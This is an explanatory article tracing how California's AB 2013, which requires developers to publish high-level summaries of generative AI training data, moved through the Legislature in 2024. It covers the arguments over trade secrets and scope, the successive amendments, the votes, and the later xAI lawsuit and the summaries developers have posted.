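# How California's AB 2013 on AI training data became law in 2024

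## What AB 2013 proposed and the path it took through the Legislature

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data used to train their systems. Generative AI produces synthetic content, such as text, images, video or audio, that resembles its training data. Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, introduced the bill on January 31, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28.

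CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) reproduces the enacted text, which gives developers until January 1, 2026 to post documentation on their own websites. They must post again before each later release or substantial modification, meaning an update that materially changes a system's function or performance. The duty covers AI systems released since January 1, 2022, whether free or paid. A "developer" is any person, partnership, corporation or government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for the public. Under the law, training includes testing, validating and fine tuning (further training an existing model to change its behavior or performance).

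The law mainly requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training datasets as a whole, covering twelve items. Developers must identify the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, and describe the types of data points and their number, which can be a rough range. They must state whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether the data include personal information or aggregate information about consumers. They must also explain any cleaning or processing and the reason for it, give the period of collection and the dates of first use, and state whether they used synthetic data, which is artificial data made to share some statistical features of real data. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or aircraft operation, as well as defense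 systems available only to a federal entity.

That text applies regardless of the developer's location, size or revenue. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads it as covering any individual, corporation or government agency that builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use by Californians. A company in Paris or Beijing with a public chatbot has the same duty as one in San Francisco, unless it blocks Californians from using the chatbot, and anyone in the world can read what it posts.

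Irwin sat on the Assembly committee that first heard the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*, her other bills that session dealt with information security in state agencies, local government websites, data breaches, cybersecurity education and false advertising of digital goods. AB 2013 was author-sponsored, meaning that it had no outside organization as its official sponsor.

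### What legislators heard about training data

Before a California committee hears a bill, its staff write an analysis that explains what the bill would change and often lists its supporters and opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), written for the April 30 hearing, said that Californians had no insight into which data went into which products. It argued that people could not make informed decisions when they bought AI products or handed over sensitive information in exchange for a service. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), written for the June 25 hearing, was slightly more cautious and found "very little transparency".

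Senate staff's clearest example was OpenAI, which declined to share details of how it had constructed the dataset for GPT-4 when it launched the model in 2023, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." Staff took this example from an article by Jack Hardinges and colleagues in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. As another reason for the industry's silence, the article quoted a finding by Schaul and colleagues that many companies did not document their training data even internally, for fear of discovering personal information, copyrighted work or other material they had taken without consent. If that was right, some developers would have trouble complying with a disclosure law even if they wanted to.

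Both sets of staff also quoted at length from a *New York Times* investigation of April 6, 2024. Its reporters found that OpenAI, Google and Meta had cut corners and debated bending the law in their search for data. Managers, lawyers and engineers at Meta had discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to obtain long works, and gathering copyrighted material from across the internet even if lawsuits followed. Google and OpenAI had transcribed YouTube videos to collect the text. The story came out more than two months after Irwin introduced AB 2013, so it cannot have prompted the bill.

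The Assembly analysis also cited a December 2023 report by researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, who found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a common dataset for training image models. Third parties later confirmed much of it. The makers of LAION-5B had built it by automatic scraping, and some of the images came from sites such as Reddit and Twitter. Staff added that developers could not then remove data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

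Of these examples, compulsory disclosure directly addresses only OpenAI's refusal. The conduct in the *Times* report and the images in LAION-5B are problems with how data was collected, and AB 2013 never prohibited the use of any data. A developer could comply by stating that its datasets included copyrighted work and personal information. No version of the bill required developers to say whether their data included illegal images. A developer that had trained on LAION-5B would have had to disclose the dataset's source or owner, but readers would have had to connect that with the Stanford findings themselves.

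### The text of January 31

The bill that Irwin introduced was much shorter than the eventual law and in one respect much broader. It applied to AI of every kind. As LegiScan's *CA AB2013* (2024) reproduces it, the text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can "generate content and make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans set. It drew no line between generative AI and the predictive kind, for which Assembly staff gave the example of Netflix suggesting a show. For each dataset, a developer would have had to post five facts:

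1. its source or owner;
2. a clear definition of each category of data point in it;
3. the period over which someone collected the data;
4. the dates on which the developer first and last used it;
5. whether the developer had bought it or licensed it, or whether it was in the public domain.

The developer would also have had to disclose whether it had used synthetic data or was still using it, a requirement that remained in the final law. Assembly staff were concerned that a model trained on AI output can reinforce its own mistakes, and that over several generations the errors accumulate until the output is useless, a process known as model collapse. They quoted a *Scientific American* article describing a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output, in which the tenth responded to a prompt about historical English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits.

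The January text required a description of "each dataset", so a developer that had combined hundreds of datasets would have had to write hundreds of descriptions. The enacted law requires only one summary. But the January text did not cover personal information, and it addressed copyright only through the fifth item. It set a single deadline of January 1, 2026, with no duty to update, and included no exemptions or penalties.

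### From first reading to chaptering

A California legislator with an idea for a bill sends it to the Office of Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's lawyers, for drafting. The bill's introduction counts as the first of three readings. The bill must then wait 30 days for a hearing, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. AB 2013 therefore could not have a hearing before March 2. The Rules Committee of the house assigns the bill to a policy committee by subject. If that committee passes it, the bill goes to the floor for a second reading and then a third, when members debate it and vote.

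The other house then repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The Secretary of State gives each new law a chapter number, which is known as chaptering.

Legislators can amend a bill at several points, and they amended AB 2013 at most of them. The California Office of Legislative Counsel's *Glossary* notes that authors may amend their own bills before a hearing if the committee chair approves. Irwin did this once in each house. A committee can also pass a bill with the recommendation that the floor adopt certain changes, which led to the May version. The Senate made the last changes on its floor in August.

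The dates below come from Plural Policy's *AB 2013* (2024), a record of the bill's history.

| Date (2024) | Stage | Version of the text |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Irwin introduces the bill in the Assembly | Introduced: all AI systems, five facts per dataset |
| February 12 | The bill goes to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | |
| April 22 | Irwin amends the bill before its hearing | First amended version: a longer list for each dataset |
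| April 30 | The Assembly committee hears the bill and passes it with amendments | |
| May 2 | The Assembly adopts the committee's amendments | Second amended version: a high-level summary of the datasets together |
| May 20 | The Assembly passes the bill | |
| May 29 | The bill goes to the Senate Judiciary Committee | |
| June 17 | Irwin amends the bill before its Senate hearing | Third amended version: more exemptions |
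| June 25 | The Senate committee hears the bill and passes it | |
| August 19 | The Senate amends the bill on the floor | Fourth amended version: generative AI only |
| August 26 | The Senate passes the bill | |
| August 27 | The Assembly concurs in the Senate's amendments | |
| September 5 | The bill reaches the governor | |
| September 28 | Newsom signs the bill, which becomes Chapter 817 of the Statutes of 2024 | Same text as August 19 |

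Assembly Rule 77 would have made members wait until August 28 to take up the Senate's changes, but they suspended the rule and voted on August 27. The legislative year closed on August 31.

### The nonfiscal route

The table does not include the Appropriations Committee because AB 2013 skipped it in both houses. Appropriations is each house's fiscal committee, and about 80% of California bills pass through a fiscal committee, according to the California Globe. AB 2013 did not because it was labeled "nonfiscal", meaning it had no state cost that an appropriations committee needed to review. Legislative Counsel decides on this label, which appeared below the digest of the introduced bill as "Fiscal Committee: NO".

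The California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1* (2023) sets out the joint rules for the session. Under these rules, a bill must go to the fiscal committee of each house if it would appropriate money, cause substantial state spending, substantially change state revenue, or save the state substantial money by cutting or moving an agency's existing duties. AB 2013 did none of this, since developers would write the documentation and post it on their own websites, and no state office had to collect or check it. The definition of "developer" did include state agencies, so a public body with its own AI system might have had some paperwork to do, but the bill's fiscal label stayed the same through every amendment.

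In each house, the bill went through one policy committee and then to the floor. It did not go to the appropriations committees, where many bills die. The California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* describes how these committees move bills above a certain cost, $150,000 in the Assembly and as little as $50,000 in the Senate, to a "suspense file". Twice a year, each committee goes quickly through hundreds of these bills and announces which may proceed. The rest are dead for the year, and the chairs seldom explain why in public. AB 2013 had no fiscal label, but that did not guarantee it would avoid this step. *Referral of Fiscal Bills in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2025) points out that some bills without the label are still sent to the fiscal committees.

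Two other training-data bills from the same session, both by Assembly privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, took a longer route through the Legislature. AB 3204, her Data Digesters Registration Act, would have created a public registry of organizations that train AI on the personal data of 1,000 or more people or households. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3204 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), these organizations would have registered every year, paid a fee and listed the categories of personal information they used. Failure to register would have cost $200 a day at first and eventually $5,000 a day. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, would have run the registry, which made the bill fiscal even though the fees were meant to offset the cost. Committee staff considered AB 3204 broadly compatible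 with AB 2013, because the registry would show who was training AI on personal information and Irwin's bill would require more detail from some of the same developers. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Unofficial Results* (2024) for May 16 list AB 3204 as "Hold in committee". The full Assembly passed AB 2013 four days later.

AB 2877 got further. It would have barred developers from training AI on the personal information of children under 16 without consent, which a parent would give for the youngest. Even with consent, developers would have had to deidentify and aggregate the data first. The bill passed the Assembly, and the Senate Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file on August 5. The committee held it there on August 15, according to CalMatters' *AB 2877* (2024).

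The nonfiscal label removed two chances for AB 2013 to die without explanation, but the failure of two other bills does not show that the label saved it. Both would have imposed more on developers than Irwin's bill did, one through fees and fines and the other through an outright restriction on what they could use, and either might have failed for that reason alone. Assembly Appropriations also did not stop every AI bill. On the day it held AB 3204, it passed another Bauer-Kahan bill, AB 2930, on automated decision tools.

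AB 2013 would cost the state little, but it named no enforcer and set no penalty, whereas AB 3204 came with an agency to run it and a schedule of fines. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected AB 2013 to be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law, a general California statute against unlawful or unfair business practices that can also be used to enforce other laws.

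## The cases made for and against the bill

Irwin presented AB 2013 to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on April 30, 2024, and argued for it as a consumer measure. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she said that industry was adopting AI faster than consumers were gaining confidence in it, and that many people had valid questions about how developers built these products and whether they were better than what they replaced. She wanted to start with the selection of training data because she saw it as the foundation of an AI system.

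She said buyers could use the disclosures to decide whether to trust a product, to compare it with competing ones, or to guard against its shortcomings. For example, a business that learned a chatbot's data ended in 2022 could check anything the chatbot wrote about later events.

Irwin gave another reason for the bill in an interview for KQED's *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*. At a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures, she had heard doctors discuss using AI to dispense medication. It was unclear whether the systems were biased, since their makers did not have to disclose the training data. She wondered whether such a system might resemble a drug trial that had tested only white suburban men.

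That is a strong case for disclosure, but AB 2013 did not fit it well. No version required developers to state the age, sex or race of the people in their data. From late April until August, the bill called for a definition of each category of data point, with sample values. A hospital might have learned from this that a dataset recorded patients' race, but not how many patients of each race it covered. From June, the bill also exempted systems built only for a hospital's own medical staff.

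The industry could not easily dismiss Irwin as hostile or uninformed. She had worked as an engineer, and TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, had named her its "Legislator of the Year" in 2017. Critics had accused her of using a 2019 bill to weaken the state's privacy law for the industry's benefit while her husband was chief operating officer of Amazon-owned Ring. TechNet opposed AB 2013, as did nearly every other group lobbying for the major technology companies, KQED reported.

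### What other supporters wanted

Most of the organizations behind AB 2013 had concerns other than helping consumers compare products. The California Labor Federation, the state's main union federation, was concerned with people who never choose the AI that affects them. Senate staff quoted its letter in their June analysis, which CalMatters reproduces. The federation pointed out that AI can make hiring decisions and evaluate employees' performance, while the public cannot see the data behind those judgments. It wanted people to be able to find out whether developers had used their personal information, and to challenge systems trained on biased data. Irwin's argument about comparing products has little relevance to job applicants, because they cannot choose which AI an employer uses. Disclosure would help them mainly if a union, a lawyer or a journalist read it and acted on it.

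Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, wanted to expose data that companies had gathered illegally or unethically. Assembly staff quoted its letter in an analysis reproduced by CalMatters. The letter's main example was Clearview AI, which had scraped social media to build a database of almost 20 billion images. The images were public, but the sites' policies forbade scraping on that scale for profit. Oakland Privacy also mentioned the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and described the law on using such data as "wildly unsettled". It saw this as a reason to require disclosure early, since courts and legislators would make better decisions about what developers could take if they knew what developers had already taken.

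The Concept Art Association, which represents artists in the entertainment industry, objected to the taking of artists' work itself. In a letter that CalMatters reproduces, it called the prevailing way of acquiring data "unscrupulous, opaque and predatory" and described AB 2013 as a "first stone on the path to protection". The bill was a limited step, since it gave artists no right to refuse the use of their work or to be paid for it, and did not require developers to name them. An illustrator might learn that a model had trained on images from a site where she had posted her portfolio, but she would have to find out for herself whether her own images were among them.

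The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for openness about training data, supplied the only witness for the bill on April 30. Rob Eleveld, its co-founder and chairman, had been chief executive of software companies four times, and the most recent had used machine learning for ten years. He told the committee that the largest developers of generative AI were neither open nor accountable, and that everyone else was following their example. He said that perhaps the most important item in the bill was whether private information had gone into a model. He warned legislators against repeating their inaction in the early years of social media. According to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*, the group's founders also worked closely with the bill's backers and suggested changes to the text.

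Joe Patterson, presiding as the committee's vice chair, asked Eleveld whether it worried him that California might have such a law when the other 49 states and other countries did not. Eleveld, who had spent most of his career managing small businesses, said it did not and that he did not think the bill would hold back innovation. Senate staff later pointed to signs of demand outside California. News organizations including the Associated Press and Gannett had called on regulators to require transparency about all training sets, and two members of Congress had introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure standards.

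### The industry coalition's objections

Most of the bill's opponents took the position "oppose unless amended", meaning they would oppose the bill unless it was changed in ways they specified. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote on behalf of a coalition that included TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association, as well as associations of banks, insurers and land title companies.

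That membership helps explain the coalition's requests, since banks and insurers use a lot of statistical software that few people would think of as AI. The coalition complained that the bill's definition of AI arguably covered regression models, which are formulas that predict one quantity from others, and even the most rudimentary prediction software. It wanted the bill limited to "high-risk" AI, which would exclude systems that only perform a narrow procedural task. It argued that disclosing the training data of such systems would burden businesses for little or no public benefit.

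Ronak Daylami, who spoke for CalChamber on April 30, added two practical objections. She said that because the bill covered existing products, a business could not comply if it had not kept the necessary records when it developed a system years earlier. She also said the number of systems and the detail required for each would make the work unmanageable. Dylan Hoffman of TechNet endorsed her comments. Among the bill's supporters, Eleveld said the requirements were not "heavy-handed", and Secure Justice wrote that they would not impose an undue burden.

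Daylami's point about missing records is hard to rebut in the case of an honest developer who had no reason to keep them. But a general exemption for developers without records would also have rewarded any company that avoided keeping them for fear of what it might find.

The coalition also cited unclear terms and exposure to liability. In a letter that staff were still quoting in August, the Software & Information Industry Association repeated most of these complaints and said it would remain opposed unless the bill changed.

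### Trade secrets

The two sides answered each other directly on trade secrets. Daylami did not believe that Irwin meant to expose any, but she argued that choosing data for a model takes expertise and judgment, and that the selection is itself proprietary. On this view, a list of datasets can be a trade secret even if every dataset on it is well known.

Patterson said that trade secrets had concerned him too, and that the committee's amendments were heading in the right direction. Eleveld then said that most of the secrets lay in how a company processed and organized its data, and that the bill required only an outline of the types of data going in.

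His co-founder Jai Jaisimha was blunter before the Senate Judiciary Committee on June 25. According to the Transparency Coalition's *California's Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*, he called the trade-secret argument a "false narrative" and said people knew more about what was in a pack of gum than in AI models. He said generative models were largely built on the same data and differed because of the ingenuity that went into training them. The bill did not require developers to disclose their training methods.

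The weakness in this reply was that, at the time of both hearings, the bill required "a description of any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data. If the secrets were in the processing, as Eleveld said, the bill covered the very thing he wanted to leave alone. The Senate did not soften that requirement until August.

Both men also pointed to licensing deals. Eleveld listed OpenAI's agreements with the *Financial Times*, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, and Shutterstock's with Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. Jaisimha asked why an industry that considered its data secret insisted on "loudly announcing every single licensing deal". These announcements show that suppliers' names are often public, but they do not fully answer Daylami's objection, because they leave out the rest of a model's training data and the proportions of the mix. The version of the bill before the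 committee on April 30 would have revealed much of that, since it called for the source and number of data points of every dataset. Her objection was therefore considerably stronger against that version than against the summary requirement that replaced it two days later.

### Chamber of Progress and competition

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill outright. It argued that mandatory disclosure "stifles competition in the digital marketplace" and could reveal important business information and strategies. It wrote that competition gives consumers better services and encourages platforms to innovate. By June it had added that the risk of revealing business information remained even when platforms stated that their datasets were protected intellectual property.

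CalChamber's coalition could have dropped its opposition if Irwin had changed enough of the text. Chamber of Progress objected to the disclosure requirement itself, so a narrower definition or a later start date would not have met its main argument, that disclosure would harm competition. Requiring a leading company to reveal its sources should increase competition at first, because smaller rivals can learn from them. It could reduce competition later if companies stopped investing in good data because others could copy their choices, but the passages that staff quoted from the group's letters did not include this argument. Irwin could also argue that the bill would help competition, since she wanted buyers to compare products.

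Chamber of Progress had a sound complaint about the bill's drafting. The bill introduced its list of disclosures with the words "including, but not be limited to", so a developer could answer every item and still not know whether it had done enough. The phrase remained in the enacted law.

### Whether buyers could use the information

The industry coalition challenged Irwin's case most directly by doubting that disclosure would help buyers at all. It wrote that a model trained on certain data will not necessarily perform as needed for a particular use. The Transparency Coalition held that training data was a primary factor in the safety and reliability of generative AI output. The two claims are compatible, because data can matter a great deal to a model's performance even if a buyer cannot predict that performance from a short description of the data.

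Jaisimha's defense on trade secrets made it harder for Irwin to argue that the summaries would help buyers choose between models. If generative models are built on largely the same data and differ in how companies train them, a buyer who compares two summaries will find few differences. The reasons Oakland Privacy and the Concept Art Association gave do not depend on such differences, because it is worth knowing that a developer took private or copyrighted material even if all its competitors did too.

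Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared the disclosures to a list of ingredients, which can be easier to interpret than the taste of the finished dish. The comparison suggests a more limited use than Irwin's. An ingredients list is a poor guide to which of two meals is better but very useful to someone who needs to avoid nuts. A law firm could similarly use the AB 2013 disclosures to avoid products trained on personal information.

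A firm can benefit from a developer's documentation only if it can understand it. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, wrote that the right format depended on the intended reader. Highly technical documents would suit engineers and scientists, who could act as a check on developers. But if Irwin wanted to inform reasonably tech-savvy members of the public, the group warned, the bill would probably have to prescribe a format, or developers might publish documents that were "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer". Irwin's stated purpose was to inform consumers, but no version of the bill prescribed a format beyond requiring developers to post the documentation on their websites.

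### Coverage, detail and enforcement

Nobody at the April hearing defended secrecy itself. Daylami said that CalChamber's members valued transparency because it maintained their customers' trust, and Irwin had made a similar point a few minutes earlier. The sides disagreed over which systems the bill should cover, how much developers should have to reveal, and who could sue them.

At that stage, the bill covered AI of every kind, including existing products, while the industry coalition wanted it to cover only new, high-risk systems. Supporters' most troubling examples were AI that helps dispense drugs, AI that judges job applicants, and Clearview's database of faces. All of these would probably count as high-risk, but none has to involve generative AI. The coalition's limit might therefore have still covered the systems that most worried the Labor Federation. The Senate later limited the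 bill to generative AI, which excluded many of them.

Eleveld, the bill's main witness, was closer to CalChamber than to the artists on how much detail the bill should require. An artist looking for her own work needs specifics, but Eleveld was content with an outline of the types of data. Daylami welcomed the committee's proposal for a high-level summary and said that CalChamber was working on further amendments.

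The industry coalition wanted the bill to rule out a private right of action, which would let individuals sue developers. None of the supporters whom committee staff quoted asked for fines, inspections or any other means of enforcement.

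## How amendments answered the main disputes

Before the April 30 hearing, the coalition led by CalChamber asked for four changes to AB 2013: a tighter definition of "training" along with a limit to high-risk AI, a narrower definition of "developer", an exemption for systems already in use, and a clause ruling out private lawsuits. Assembly committee staff addressed each request in their analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, and mostly sided with Irwin.

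The bill counted testing, validating and fine tuning as training. Staff agreed that these were not fundamental to training, since testing, for instance, measures what a model has already learned. They suggested borrowing a definition from AB 3204, under which training means exposing AI to data to change how its outputs relate to its inputs. The duty to describe test data could then go elsewhere in the bill. No later version of the bill adopted this suggestion. Staff did not respond to the request to limit the bill to high-risk AI.

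They called the definition of "developer" broad but not vague, since anyone who produced or substantially modified an AI system through training would have to describe the data they had used. They also saw no reason for a consumer protection bill to exempt products that consumers were already using. But they accepted that some developers might have no record of when they had first and last used a dataset, and suggested a narrow exemption for such cases. They saw no need for a clause barring private lawsuits.

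### From five facts to eleven

Before the hearing, Irwin's amendments of April 22 had raised the number of facts required for each dataset from five to eleven. The bill texts on CalMatters show six additions: the dataset's purpose, its number of data points, whether it included copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, whether it included personal information, whether it included aggregate consumer information, and how the developer had cleaned or processed it. Developers would also have had to give sample values for each category of data and, if they had merged a dataset with others, make the same disclosures for the originals. The main concession to developers was an exemption for security systems.

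The next three rounds of amendments removed much of this.

| Provision | Introduced (January 31) | Widest version (April 22) | Enacted (text of August 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | All AI | Generative AI only |
| Older systems | Covered | Covered | Covered if released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022 |
| Form of disclosure | Description of each dataset | Description of each dataset | High-level summary of the datasets together |
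| Number of data points | Not required | A figure, or an estimate for a changing dataset | A general range is enough |
| Content of the data | Definition of each category | Definition of each category, with format and sample values | Types of data points |
| Cleaning and processing | Not required | A description, with the purpose | Whether there was any, with the purpose |
| Dates of use | First and last | First and last | First only |
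| Exempt purposes | None | Security | Security, aircraft operation, and defense systems available only to a federal entity |
| Enforcer or penalty | None named | None named | None named |

The bill texts are more reliable than the legislative analyses for dating these changes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for June 25 still listed the date of last use, which the June 17 text had removed. The Assembly's analysis of the August 19 version lists all the Senate's amendments together, although several date from June.

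### Generative AI instead of high-risk AI

In June, the coalition was still asking lawmakers to limit the bill to high-risk AI. Its letter, which Senate staff quoted in the analysis on CalMatters, also asked that the bill cover only systems capable of "operating with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase from the definition of AI used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The Assembly had already adopted almost the same words on May 2, when it replaced the bill's definition of AI with one from other bills. The new definition covered machine-based systems that vary in their autonomy and can infer from their input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The change probably did little for the banks and insurers, because much ordinary prediction software arguably still fitted the definition.

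On August 19, the Senate narrowed the bill in a different way, limiting it to generative AI with no test of risk.

The June text covered software that reads job applications and only gives each applicant a score out of 100, because a score is an output that can influence what happens to an application. The vendor would have had to summarize the data behind the scores, including whether it contained personal information. Under the August text, the AI must be able to generate "derived synthetic content" that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data. A score is not such content, so the vendor does not have to disclose anything. This is less clear if the vendor built the product on a large language model, which can write text even if the employer sees only a number.

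A program that draws birthday cards, on the other hand, is covered. A high-risk limit would probably have reversed both results.

The California Labor Federation wrote a letter supporting AB 2013 as a bill about AI that "makes predictions, recommendations, or decisions". On August 19, the Senate removed most such systems from the bill, but its floor analysis of August 20 still quoted the letter and listed the federation as a supporter.

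The list of opponents had changed much more. Senate staff counted eleven opposing organizations on June 28 but only three on August 20: Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. CalChamber and the associations of bankers, insurers and land title companies were no longer listed. Staff gave no reason, and the background section of the same analysis still named CalChamber as an opponent, so the list is imperfect evidence. But these groups had worried about predictive software, and the August text excluded most of it. The amendments seem to have done more to satisfy businesses that use AI than businesses that make it.

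Even after amendments narrowed AB 2013, *Shine the Light*, a note by the law firm O'Melveny, described it as potentially the most comprehensive law on AI data transparency in the United States.

### Exemptions

The security exemption uses a definition from California's consumer privacy law. That definition covers detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and other illegal acts, and protecting people's physical safety. In August, the Senate extended it from businesses to any developer or user. Security must be the system's sole purpose, so a general chatbot that can also spot phishing emails does not qualify.

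The exemptions for aircraft and defense systems date from June 17, when the bill still covered all AI. They probably matter less now that the law covers only generative AI, because most flight software and fraud detectors do not generate content.

Another June change, to the definition of "developer", excluded systems made for a developer's corporate affiliates or for hospital medical staff. In the final text, the definition requires that a system be for "members of the public", which does not include either group. The wording does not require the hospital to have built the system itself. Read literally, it would let a company sell a diagnostic chatbot to hospital doctors without posting anything, as long as the company did not offer it to anyone else.

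### Older systems

The June 17 text addressed Daylami's complaint about missing records. For any system available before January 1, 2025, a developer would have needed to use only information "reasonably available" to it. If it could not find the information, it would have had to say so and describe its search. This was much broader than the exemption Assembly staff had suggested, which covered only the dates of use. It would also have been hard to enforce, since a company with poor records could have posted an account of a failed search instead of a summary.

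The Senate deleted this provision on August 19 and instead exempted systems released before January 1, 2022, unless the developer has substantially modified them since then.

The final text is stricter than the June text for systems released between 2022 and 2024 because it makes no allowance for missing records. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is one of these systems. The Senate floor analysis described the August amendments as relaxing the documentation requirements. Most of them did, but removing the allowance for missing records did not. The Software & Information Industry Association still complained in August that the bill applied retroactively.

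### Who must disclose after fine tuning

Before the Assembly's final vote, staff told members that the Senate had limited the disclosure requirements to "the original developers" of a system, "even if a third party further trains the system through fine-tuning."

Anyone who substantially modifies an AI system for the public counts as a developer, and a substantial modification can include "the results of retraining or fine tuning." For example, a company might fine tune another developer's model on court opinions and sell the result to the public as a legal research assistant. If the fine tuning materially changes how the model performs, the company is a developer and must post documentation.

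Staff may have been describing a narrower change. Since June 17, the bill had required documentation only of data "used by the developer". The legal research company would therefore have to describe its court opinions but not the original model's training data, which it might know nothing about, and the original developer would not have to describe the court opinions. This sensibly addressed the coalition's complaint about how the bill assigned responsibilities to different kinds of developer. But it did not exempt companies that fine-tune models, so an Assembly member who relied on the analysis would have misunderstood who was covered.

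### How much detail

The most important change to the level of detail came on May 2, when "a description of each dataset" became "a high-level summary of the datasets". Assembly staff had proposed the change to protect trade secrets. They reasoned that even if no single fact on the list was proprietary, competitors might combine the facts to infer exactly which data a developer had used. For example, the source of a dataset might be a large website that thousands of people have copied, but a precise count, a collection period and a few sample values could show which copy the developer had.

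The amendment kept all eleven items and mostly made their nouns plural. The law still requires developers to disclose "the sources or owners of the datasets", but does not specify whether they must name every source or can write something like "publicly available websites".

Later amendments reduced the detail developers had to disclose. On June 17, Irwin allowed developers to give the number of data points in general ranges, and dropped the date of last use and the separate disclosures for merged datasets. On August 19, the Senate replaced definitions and sample values with "types of data points", which means the types of labels for labeled data and general characteristics for unlabeled data. The developer of an image generator can now state that its training images have captions without showing a sample caption.

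The Senate also replaced "a description of any cleaning, processing, or other modification" with a statement of whether there was any. Developers must still give the purpose of any changes, but a company that filtered out violent images can say it did so for safety without explaining how the filter works. This largely protects processing methods, where most of the trade secrets lay, according to Eleveld.

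An edit on June 17 made the bill stricter. Since April, the bill had required developers to disclose whether their data included protected material "requiring the purchase or licensure of the data". A developer that believed it could lawfully train on copyrighted books without a license could have argued that none of its data met that description. Irwin removed the phrase, so developers must now disclose that they used protected material whether or not they think they needed permission. This may have been the most useful amendment for the artists supporting the bill. The Senate floor analysis still contained the old wording on August 20.

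### Enforcement

None of the four rounds of amendments added an enforcer or a penalty, which left the Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement. Assembly staff declined to recommend a ban on private suits because the usual practice is to set out what a bill permits or requires, "rather than to laboriously outline actions that are not meant to be taken." The enacted text does not create a right to sue or rule one out, so the coalition did not get the ban it wanted.

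Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that the state Justice Department had since requested money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement. The request seems inconsistent with the bill's nonfiscal label, but developers have little reason to write good summaries if nobody checks them.

### Later tests of the compromises

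xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The company argues that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. According to Popular AI, it has told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. That is close to the concern that led Assembly staff to propose the high-level summary, except that xAI considers even the summary too revealing.

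The state's lawyers rely on the compromise, answering that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Bonta repeated Irwin's consumer argument in a July 2026 filing, summarized in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). He argued that the disclosures help consumers choose between models and are "classic commercial speech", which states can regulate more easily than other speech. Groups supporting the law, including the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), added that xAI had already complied without apparent harm to its business.

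On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. He found that the company had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question resembles Chamber of Progress's complaint about the phrase "but not be limited to". The court had not ruled as of November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a decision may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

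Developers' published summaries are very general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and groups their data into broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's disclosure also uses broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. A buyer could learn little from these categories about which model suits a particular job, and they hardly support xAI's fear that disclosure would help its rivals. Whether they satisfy the law depends on how specifically developers must describe "the sources or owners of the datasets."

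They are even less useful to an illustrator trying to find out whether her drawings were used. In 2025, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412, which would let copyright holders ask a developer directly whether it had used their work.

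## The votes, Governor Newsom's signature and the veto of SB 1047

AB 2013 never came close to losing a vote. A bill of its kind needs 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate, and Democrats held far more seats than that in both houses. The table uses the official history and roll calls that CalMatters reproduces.

| Date (2024) | Vote | Ayes–noes | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
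| April 30 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8–1 | Dixon |
| May 20 | Assembly floor | 56–8 | Alanis, Davies, Dixon, Vince Fong, Gallagher, Hoover, Joe Patterson, Sanchez |
| June 25 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 10–1 | Niello |
| August 26 | Senate floor | 38–0 | Nobody |
| August 27 | Assembly floor, concurrence | 75–0 | Nobody |

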